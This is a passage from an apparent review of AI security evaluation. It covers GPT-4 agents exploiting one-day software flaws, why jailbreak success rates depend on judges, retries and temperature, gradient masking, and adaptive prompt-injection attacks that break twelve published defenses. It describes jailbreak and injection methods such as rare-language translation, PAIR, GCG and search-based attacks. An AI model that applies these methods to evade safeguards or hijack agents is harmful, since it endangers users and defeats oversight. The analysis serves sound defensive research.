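The much-cited paper *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) had several of these problems at once. Fang and colleagues tested whether a model could break into software through flaws that were public but that some users had not yet patched. They collected 15 such flaws in open-source software and set up copies of the software in an isolated environment. They gave GPT-4 a browser, a terminal, web search and the official description of each flaw. It exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none.

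The 87% counts a flaw as exploited if any of five tries worked. The success rate per try was 40%. The two figures fit together, because if every flaw had a 40% chance of falling on each try, the chance of at least one success in five would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^5 \approx 0.92$$

The higher figure matters more to an attacker who can retry freely, but anyone comparing it with another study's result needs to know how many tries that study allowed. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of 15 flaws, or 7%. The experiment therefore showed that GPT-4 could often exploit a flaw that someone else had found and described. That skill is worrying, but much narrower than hacking unaided.

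Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, disputed the same group's earlier paper in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* and rejected the new paper's conclusions in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). Rohlf pointed out that the test set was small and consisted mostly of common types of flaw in web software. That is a good reason not to treat 87% as a rate for vulnerabilities in general, but it does not refute the narrower claim that the agent exploited these 13.

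The design has other weaknesses. The agent could search the web, so it might have found somebody else's working exploit even for the 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. Fang, Bindu and colleagues stressed those 11 because the model is unlikely to have memorised them. They also reported that two standard scanning tools exploited none of the flaws, but they could not run the tools on several of them, and the tools are not built to exploit flaws on their own.

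Outsiders had no good way to settle these doubts. The group withheld the prompt from the public version "for ethical reasons" but offered it on request. They judged success by hand and named the model only as GPT-4. It was probably a GPT-4 Turbo snapshot, because the knowledge cutoff they gave, 6 November 2023, matches that snapshot's label. At least one of the smaller figures can't be right as printed. The group reported that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the 11 later flaws without the descriptions, but no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage, while five out of nine does. A reader with the logs could have found the cause in minutes.

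Two surveys of the field repeat the headline 87% figure without most of this context. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) notes that the agent had the descriptions but omits the 40% rate per try. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) omits both.

Rerunning the experiment now would mainly be of historical interest, because current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was. In 2026 Anthropic set its models a harder task, based on 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes in its source code before users receive them. The median gap for these patches was 19 days, during which an attacker could work out the flaw from the fix and exploit it. Anthropic ran the tests on that part of the browser alone, because this makes it simple to check whether an exploit works. The patches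 are public, so another team could try the same 18.

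## Why does the same jailbreak score 96% in one evaluation and 3% in another?

Two teams can run the same jailbreak on the same model and report very different success rates without either making a mistake. The rate depends on the judge, on how many answers the attacker may collect for each request, and on the settings that control how random the model's word choices are. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) noted that researchers had no agreed way to decide whether a jailbreak had worked.

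*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a jailbreak's score depends on the judge used to decide whether it succeeded. One of the attacks tested translates a harmful request into languages that are rare in models' training data, such as Zulu. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to one judge and in 4 (2.7%) according to another.

### Eight attacks and three judges

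Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreaks against three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). Each model got the same 50 AdvBench requests, so each attack had 150 test cases.

The simplest judge was keyword matching, which counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. Another was a classifier from earlier research, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The last was a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test from Souly, Lu and colleagues' *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). Those instructions ask whether the answer is a refusal, and how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5. After rescaling so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, the score is

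$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore always scores zero. An answer rated 3 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 0.25)/2, or 0.375, which is a failure here because Nguyen and colleagues required more than 0.5.

The table gives the number of successes out of 150, added up over the three models.

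| Attack | What it does to the request | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | Translates it into four rare languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| PAIR | Has a second model keep revising it | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| Rewriting | Has the target model rephrase it | 132 | 23 | 34 |
| DeepInception | Places it inside a layered story | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| GCG | Adds a string of characters found by computer search | 99 | 32 | 40 |
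| AutoDAN | Evolves a wording by repeated selection | 95 | 10 | 55 |
| Persuasion | Adds arguments for answering | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| In-context attack | Puts examples of harmful answers before it | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| No attack | Leaves it unchanged | 19 | 2 | 12 |

Translation ranks first by keyword matching but last by the model judge, which counted fewer successes for it than for the unchanged English requests. The main reason seems to be that the models translated the foreign text instead of answering it. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 only turned the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such answers as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they don't help anyone carry out the request.

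How strict a judge is depends on the attack. The classifier counted 94 translation cases as successes and none of DeepInception's, while the model judge counted 56 of DeepInception's. For persuasion against Vicuna, the model judge found 50 successes out of 50 and keyword matching found only 46, presumably because some answers apologise before complying.

Nobody labelled the answers independently, so the study can't show which judge was right about a given answer. Qwen3-30B, one of the judges, also wrote the persuasive prompts, which it ranked first, and guided PAIR, which it ranked sixth. Some details of how each judge got its answers are also missing. When an attack produced several answers, a separate program picked one for the classifier, while the other judges could count the request as a successful jailbreak based on any of them.

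Nguyen and colleagues ran the main experiment once and did no significance tests. With 50 requests, a success rate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so small gaps between attacks on one model may be due to chance. The gap between 144 and 4 successes is too large to be due to chance. But Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023 and all three models are small, so the rates are a poor guide to how current commercial models would behave.

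### The Scots Gaelic jailbreak

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated all 520 AdvBench requests and sent them to GPT-4. Fewer than 1% of the requests got through in English, compared with 43.08% in Scots Gaelic. When an attacker could pick the best of four low-resource languages for each request, the rate was 79.04%.

Yong and colleagues had people read the answers instead of matching keywords, and counted a success only if the model engaged with the request on-topic. Nonsense and mere translations went into a separate "unclear" class. In Hmong, 28.85% of the answers were successes and 66.53% were unclear. A judge that counted everything except refusals as a success would have reported about 95% for the same answers, so this labelling removed most of the error that appears in the 2026 table.

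An on-topic answer can still be useless. The paper showed the opening lines of an answer about making a bomb, and ITPro's *Jailbreaking ChatGPT* reported that the chatbot had detailed how to make explosives. Souly and colleagues put the same Scots Gaelic request to the same version of GPT-4 and printed three complete answers. All three began much like the published one, then continued with advice as general as gathering materials and testing the result. The same team recalls in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) that they thought the replication had succeeded until they read to the end.

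Three answers to one request are too few to correct the 43% figure, but they show that the paper's main example was empty, which is a reason to doubt the others. In the first version of their paper, Souly and colleagues also tested 27 jailbreaks on 346 questions, and none averaged as high as 0.5 out of 1 against GPT-4. They warned that developers might have trained newer models to resist known attacks, which would lower the scores regardless of how the answers were judged. That is a weak explanation for the translation attack, because both teams used the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

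Their better explanation is that jailbreaks often make a model less capable, and the ones that get past its refusals are often the ones that make its answers worse. GPT-4 normally got 78% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but fell below 50% when they applied the Hmong or Zulu translation attack to the questions. Most jailbreaks also worsened the answers to harmful questions from Dolphin, an open model that had no refusals to get past because its makers had removed its safety training.

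To test which judges detect this, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers by their usefulness to someone with bad intentions. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored the answers 0.484 higher than the people did on average. A small commercial model following the team's own StrongREJECT instructions scored them only 0.012 too high, and a classifier from HarmBench, a competing test, did about as well at 0.013. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, keyword matching even tended to rank the attacks backwards, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ratings. The comparison somewhat favours StrongREJECT because its designers also wrote the raters' instructions, but that can hardly account for an error of almost half the scale.

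### What extra attempts do to a success rate

Attackers can ask again if they are refused, so many papers count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. The success rate within K attempts is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le t\le K}J(y_{i,t};P_i)$$

As in the formula for a single try, n is the number of requests, P_i is request i, and J is the judge. The term y_{i,t} is the model's answer to request i on attempt t. The maximum is 1 if at least one of the K answers passes and 0 otherwise.

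If each attempt at a request has the same chance p of success, whatever happened on the others, the chance of at least one success follows the same rule as GPT-4's five tries at each software flaw:

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If an attack has a p = 0.01 chance of working on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts works is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, even though the attack itself is no better.

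This formula applies to a single request, and using an average across requests usually overestimates the result. If one request in a hundred always worked and the rest never did, the average chance would also be 1%, but 90 attempts at each request would still break only that one. Real cases fall in between. In the 2026 study, DeepInception broke 32% of the requests to Vicuna with one answer each. If all requests had been equally hard, five answers each should have broken about 85%, but they broke 66%.

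That experiment also reversed a ranking. In the main test, the rewriting attack scored 64% against Vicuna and DeepInception scored 32%, but rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception got one answer. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception five answers and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The limit removed four of rewriting's five starting points as well as most of its answers, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The attacks also still used different amounts of compute, since rewriting makes extra calls to the model to revise and check its prompts.

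A high score may not even require a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 unchanged requests and collected 100 answers to each. In the main test, none of the judges had found that the model answered any of these requests. The model now failed on every request according to keyword matching, 80% according to the classifier, and 50% according to the model judge. One researcher read the answers and personally judged the figure to be roughly 42%.

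That informal reading matters because a judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly passes 0.7% of useless answers and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one answer for about half of all requests within 100 attempts, even if the model never helped. The human reading is therefore the best evidence that many of these successes were real and that Llama 2 could refuse a request once and then comply on a later attempt.

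How much an attacker gains by asking again depends on the model's settings, above all temperature, which controls how often the model picks something other than its most likely next word. At a temperature of zero, repeated answers are nearly identical, so extra attempts add little. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests at each of 49 combinations of settings, using two versions of Llama 2. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 answers climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed and gave others a small chance of success where they had almost none before. These changes roughly cancel out in the single-answer rate, but the small chances add up over 49 attempts.

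Less visible settings also affect scores. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) cites chat templates (the hidden formatting around a user's message) and model compression. Papers often don't report these settings, so anyone who wants a fair comparison has to work them out first.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions. The two rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately.

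Chouldechova and colleagues show how a well-cited 2023 paper failed the first condition. The paper reported success rates on Llama 2-13B of 89% for its own attack, which varies the model's settings, and 31% for GCG. For each request, the new attack could draw on 392 answers (eight at each of 49 settings), while GCG got one. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once. The new attack may still be better than GCG, but this comparison can't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 versions of each prompt that GCG creates during its search, and counting GCG as successful if any of them works.

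They also argue that a new jailbreak should have to beat simply repeating the request. A comparison of 17 jailbreaks had reported a success rate of 88% for the best one against Llama 2-7B and less than 60% for most of the others. When they sent that study's 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The judges were not identical, so the 88% and 83% are only roughly comparable.

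Some of the 160 requests don't clearly violate a company's policy, which makes the 83% less alarming. Including such requests can inflate a success rate whatever attack or judge is used. One is about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which no reasonable reading of a company's policy forbids a chatbot to explain. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. In the original study, Llama 2 answered 31% of the whole set on the first try with no jailbreak.

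The second condition fails when a judge makes different errors on different models. If α is the true success rate, the rate that the judge will report on average is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge passes, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it passes by mistake. Take two models that attackers really break half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first model it passes 76% of successes and 16% of failures, and so reports 46%. On the second it passes 90% and 30%, and reports 60%. The first model looks clearly safer, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes. This can happen in practice. The inventors of one attack noticed that Claude 2.1 had a harmless way of responding that their judges often took for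 a success, and that this was rare with other models.

### How often model judges are wrong

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four automated judges on 596 answers, about 45% of which people had labelled harmful. The judges' error rates imply that the HarmBench classifier would have reported an attack success rate of 53%, while three small chat models instructed to act as judges would have reported 36%, 8% and 3%. The chat models were usually right when they called an answer harmful, but the worst found only 6% of the harmful answers, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that almost every attack had failed.

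These models had a few billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a large current model would probably do much better. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers had assembled these 596 answers to check it.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) gave the judges a harder test in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models and used the downloadable version of the StrongREJECT judge to flag harmful-looking answers. People then labelled 6,642 of these and apparently found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, but the two percentages seem to have been swapped.) A judge that had agreed closely with people in 2024 was wrong about most of the answers it flagged here.

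One reason is the number of attempts. The Best-of-N attack retries a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes, so even a good judge has thousands of chances to flag a harmless answer as harmful. On one small model, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful.

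Four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier, agreed with the human raters only slightly more than half the time on a balanced selection of these answers. One judge had already counted every answer in the sample as a success, rightly or wrongly, so the sample lacked the easy refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. The title's comparison with a coin flip therefore applies to doubtful answers, and the judges' accuracy over a whole test would be higher. But doubtful answers determine the success rate when an attacker gets thousands of attempts.

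Asking several judges to vote doesn't solve the problem, because for some requests the judges in this study were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the people. Schwinn and colleagues had more success when they required several flagged answers before counting a request as broken. They also selected 41 requests that are easier to judge, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. A test made of those requests would be more reliable, but developers would learn less from it about the kinds of harm that are hard to recognise.

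### The case for simple measures

Keyword matching is free and gives the same count every time for the same answers and keyword list. A company that hosts a model judge can update it and change the scores, as Souly and colleagues point out. Cost is a weaker reason to use keyword matching than it used to be, since in 2024 Souly and colleagues could already run and grade a dozen jailbreaks on 313 requests for less than a dollar. Repeatability is a better reason, but researchers can also get it by downloading a fixed classifier and keeping a copy.

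Useless answers are also worth counting because they can show that a model's safety training failed, which is roughly what keyword matching measures. If a model tries to answer a dangerous question in Hmong and fails only because its Hmong is poor, its developer has a gap in safety training to fix before the next model learns the language better. Threats and hate speech can do harm simply as text, so how specific or convincing they are may matter less than it does for instructions.

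Misses are more serious than false alarms for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because a judge that misses most harmful answers, like the weakest in Gao's test, could make an unsafe model look ready. A false alarm means someone has to read an extra answer. Keyword matching can therefore serve as a first filter, provided that people or a better judge read the answers it doesn't mark as refusals, and that someone samples the marked refusals for answers that begin with an apology but still provide help.

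Another judge can rescore an old experiment only if the researchers kept every answer. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the available records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. One reason researchers don't publish answers is that they might spread dangerous material. To reduce this risk, Souly and colleagues chose only questions that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so that publishing a model's answers would reveal very little.

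## Why do published defenses fail when other people attack them?

Weak attacks produce a low success rate even if the judge makes no mistakes. Nasr and colleagues found an example in AgentDojo, a public test suite for prompt injection in which a model uses tools to do office work, such as managing a calendar. The suite's stock attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, which had no added defense. Their search program, which had also beaten Spotlighting, succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Anyone who had added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini and tested it with only the stock attack could have truthfully reported an attack success rate of 0%.

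Static tests make defenses look stronger than they are because they use attacks that existed before the defense was built. Defense developers often train on known attacks or design filters around them, and the developers of the underlying model may have trained it on the same public collection. A low attack success rate may then show only that the system resists those particular attacks.

### Gradient masking

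Researchers ran into this problem years before chatbots, in work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel so as to increase the classifier's error fastest. The standard attack takes a small step in that direction and repeats:

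$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{normalize}(\nabla L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here x_i is the picture after i steps, y is its correct label, L is the classifier's error, and α is the step size. Proj pulls the picture back if it has moved too far from the original.

A gradient-based attack searches for images that fool a classifier by using the gradient, which shows how small changes to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes the gradient uninformative without eliminating the images that fool the classifier. Thermometer encoding, a defense published in 2018, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off values, so a tiny change in brightness usually changed nothing and gave the attack no direction to follow. The test attack can't find the images that still fool the classifier, and the defense's inventors record its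 failure as robustness.

Readers can check a defense's published results for signs of masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker who can see inside the classifier should do at least as well as one who can't, and that an attacker who can change the picture without limit should always succeed. If either expectation fails, something is wrong with the attack. The original published results for thermometer encoding failed the first expectation. The best attack with full access left the classifier 80% accurate, but pictures made to fool a different classifier reduced its accuracy to 67%.

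Athalye and colleagues used a smooth ramp in place of the staircase when they calculated the slope, and accuracy fell to 30%. The defended classifier had also had adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at 47% under attack, so adding the encoding had made the classifier easier to fool. (Masking can also be an accident of the test: Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced it to a bug in the evaluation code for a defense called Sabre.)

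### Image defenses from 2017 to 2020

Some early defenses tried to detect altered images instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. One caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attack targeted only the classifier. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at both the detector and the classifier, it succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger on average. Five of the ten detectors gave no added protection against attacks aimed at them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

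A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had accepted, all of which supposedly withstood an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. The two that survived both used adversarial training, and their papers made more modest claims, with one reporting only 16% accuracy under attack.

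Researchers who proposed defenses responded by testing their own work harder. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost none had tried adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 of the recent defenses they studied. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so this isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but they reported every defense they chose.

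One of the 13 defenses, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Its inventors designed it to mask the gradient and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defenses. Many inventors had called their tests adaptive but had only rerun, unchanged, an attack that broke an earlier defense. Inventors also have a conflict of interest, because they decide when to stop attacking a defense that their own paper depends on. When Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors before publication, all but one team accepted that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

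If inventors can't be relied on to attack their own defenses well, a standard attack that takes no skill to run might help. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with no settings to tune. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower accuracy than published in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

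Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense. It would mislead as a final test, because it left k-winners-take-all with 19% accuracy when a tailored attack could reduce that to practically zero. Another limitation is that five of the 13 defenses studied by Tramèr and colleagues were detectors, and most of the work in attacking a detector is deciding what the attack should aim at. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, sensibly lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate of its robustness, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

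### Twelve defenses for language models

Nothing as dependable as AutoAttack exists for language models. Text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so gradients are a poor guide, and researchers fell back on fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than the state of image research a decade earlier. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts that Zhan and colleagues had already bypassed eight defenses against prompt injection more than half the time earlier in 2025.

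*The Attacker Moves Second* came out in October 2025. Nasr and colleagues chose 12 recent, well-known defenses to cover four approaches:

- Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to screen text.
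- Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a hidden check. MELON runs the model again without the user's request, and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions, since only the untrusted text could have prompted them.

They used four families of attack, all of which try a wording, observe the system's response and revise the most promising attempts. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose the changes. Reinforcement learning trains another model to write attacks by rewarding it for progress. Search methods have a language model rework the best earlier attempts, and in the fourth family people write and revise the attacks themselves. For each defense they chose the methods most likely to beat it, and they checked the successes by hand in case a failed attack had been scored as a success.

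Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 98% of the time against RPO. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but attacks found by search succeeded 96% of the time. PIGuard did best, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time. Data Sentinel's developers also measured whether an attacker could get the model to do a different task correctly. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

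In the comparison between 1% and over 95% for Spotlighting and sandwiching, the 1% comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against injections. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stock attack succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting, only slightly less often than the 30% with no defense. The table gives the AgentDojo results for Gemini and for GPT-5 Mini, on which the stock attack never succeeded.

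| Defense | Stock attack, Gemini | Search attack, Gemini | Median tries to succeed, Gemini | User tasks completed, Gemini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
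| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

On Gemini, the stock attack never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON, but attacks found by search succeeded 71% and 89% of the time, respectively. Although PIGuard held up better, Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that defenses based on prompting add no robustness. Their Gemini results support this, but their GPT-5 Mini results are more favorable to some defenses. For example, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without reducing task completion. That is a large difference for 80 scenarios, although the search ran only once on each and its results vary a lot between runs. They expect that a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't show it.

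The human attackers came from an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it responded. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69% within 800 tries. Much of the human advantage probably came from the number of people trying. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in about 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

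### Does a determined attacker prove too much?

Critics of such tests usually object that real attackers have limited budgets. Athalye and colleagues rejected this objection for image classifiers, arguing that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust. For language models, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues instead that defenders should aim to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers, so tests should report the cost of a successful attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same number of queries, because queries cost money and repeated suspicious requests may get an attacker noticed.

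It is reasonable to measure how much effort a defense adds for an attacker, but these 12 defenses didn't add much. The search needed a median of 13 tries to beat undefended Gemini and 46 to beat PIGuard, counting only the scenarios in which it succeeded, and a program can make 46 tries very quickly. The number of tries does matter for stronger models. In Anthropic's own adaptive tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, the attack success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

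A better objection is that a real attacker may see less than the search program did. The program learned from the model's outputs and, when attacking detectors, from their confidence scores. Somebody who plants instructions in a stranger's e-mail may never find out what the model did with them. That attacker could practise on a copy of the system if it is on sale or free to download, but not on a company's private set-up. But hiding how MELON worked was not enough to protect it. On one model, the search beat it 76% of the time without any information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full information.

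The contest gives a rough idea of how often human attackers fail. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON and 0.4% worked with it. But in a scenario with PromptGuard, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash worked more often with the defense (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). The contest did not randomly assign contestants to versions with and without the defense, so differences in who took part or how hard they tried could explain either result.

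People also defend a leaky filter as one layer among several. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. The trouble is in the arithmetic people use to add up layers. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$$

An adaptive attacker searches for inputs that both filters miss, so the misses are no longer unrelated. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that, in tests on image classifiers, combinations of weak defenses were not much more resilient than their parts. Nasr and colleagues also got past several guardrails at once. Layers are more promising when they work in different ways, such as a filter combined with a strict limit on what the model is allowed to do.

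Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates aren't comparable across all 12 defenses, because they used the test each defense's inventors chose. The 100% for Circuit Breakers counts answers to harmful requests, while the 71% for PIGuard counts hijacked office tasks, so these figures don't show which defense is better. This doesn't affect the before-and-after comparison for a single defense.

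The other criticism is that several of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which sell models and might want customers to distrust other companies' add-ons. But the choice of targets doesn't look self-serving. Model Armor is a Google product, one of the researchers had helped to invent StruQ, and another had written the guide to prompt sandwiching that the paper cites. The omission of defenses such as CaMeL deserves more attention. In CaMeL, which five of the researchers had helped to invent, the model settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Hidden text can't change a plan that already exists, so Nasr and colleagues left such defenses out because the attack is bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these defenses suit only some tasks. The reason is sound, but it means that the paper covers only 12 defenses of other kinds and can't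 show that no defense works.

### Defenses that faced adaptive attacks from the start

Some researchers who propose defenses now state the limits of their tests. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training models to resist injections, claims robustness only to static attacks. It also tried an adaptive attack program, but for most combinations of model and defense every attempt scored zero, so the program had nothing to improve on. The paper does not count this as success, since "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Reporting it as a strong result would have repeated the mistake of 2018, because an attack with no signal to follow can fail even against a weak defense.

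Other papers include adaptive attacks in their own evaluations. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defenses by the success rate of the most successful attack of each type. On one small model, the average rate was 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on another the gap was 11.5 points. These gaps are much smaller than the ones Nasr and colleagues found, which could mean that the defenses were better or the attackers were weaker.

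*MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents. It reports that the filter kept the model more accurate than any rival defense did, even against an attacker with full knowledge of the filter. But the filter's inventors designed that attack themselves, around two planted passages that match the document's topic. Most of the 13 image defenses that outside attackers broke in 2020 had passed a test of this kind, so the result is encouraging, but an outside attacker still needs to test the filter.

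The defenses with the best evidence of holding up are ordinary programs that don't rely on a model's judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to defeat nine set-ups for keeping a model from revealing secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked, while a program that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that such programs work for a narrow job. They have to know what to look for, and few harmful actions are as easy to specify as a known secret.

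Progent checks each action a model tries to take against written rules and blocks any that the rules don't permit. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with a small open model. The benchmark's stock attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attacker who knows the defense can always fall back on the stock attacks, so a good adaptive test shouldn't give a lower success rate than a static one. The 2.6% therefore suggests that the tailored attack was weak or that chance played a part. Narisetty and colleagues call it one small data point from a single attack template, and warn that researchers have still tested most rule-based defenses on fixed attacks.

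By late 2026 developers had made models themselves much harder to hijack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that leading models now do well on static tests, and that attacks from a public contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They had 16 cooperating AI agents attack several models in 100 new scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had resisted every attack in 87 scenarios after 150 tries and in 66 after the full 320. After 320 tries, Gemini 3.8 Flash had done so in only 10 scenarios, and the open model Kimi K3 in one.

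The agents' goal was to trigger an arbitrary, usually harmless action, and Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini, so these figures don't measure how often the products would do harm. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries. It lost 13 scenarios only when the attacking agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. An adaptive test can therefore go out of date, as static ones do, because a model with a perfect score against current attackers may still lose to stronger ones later.

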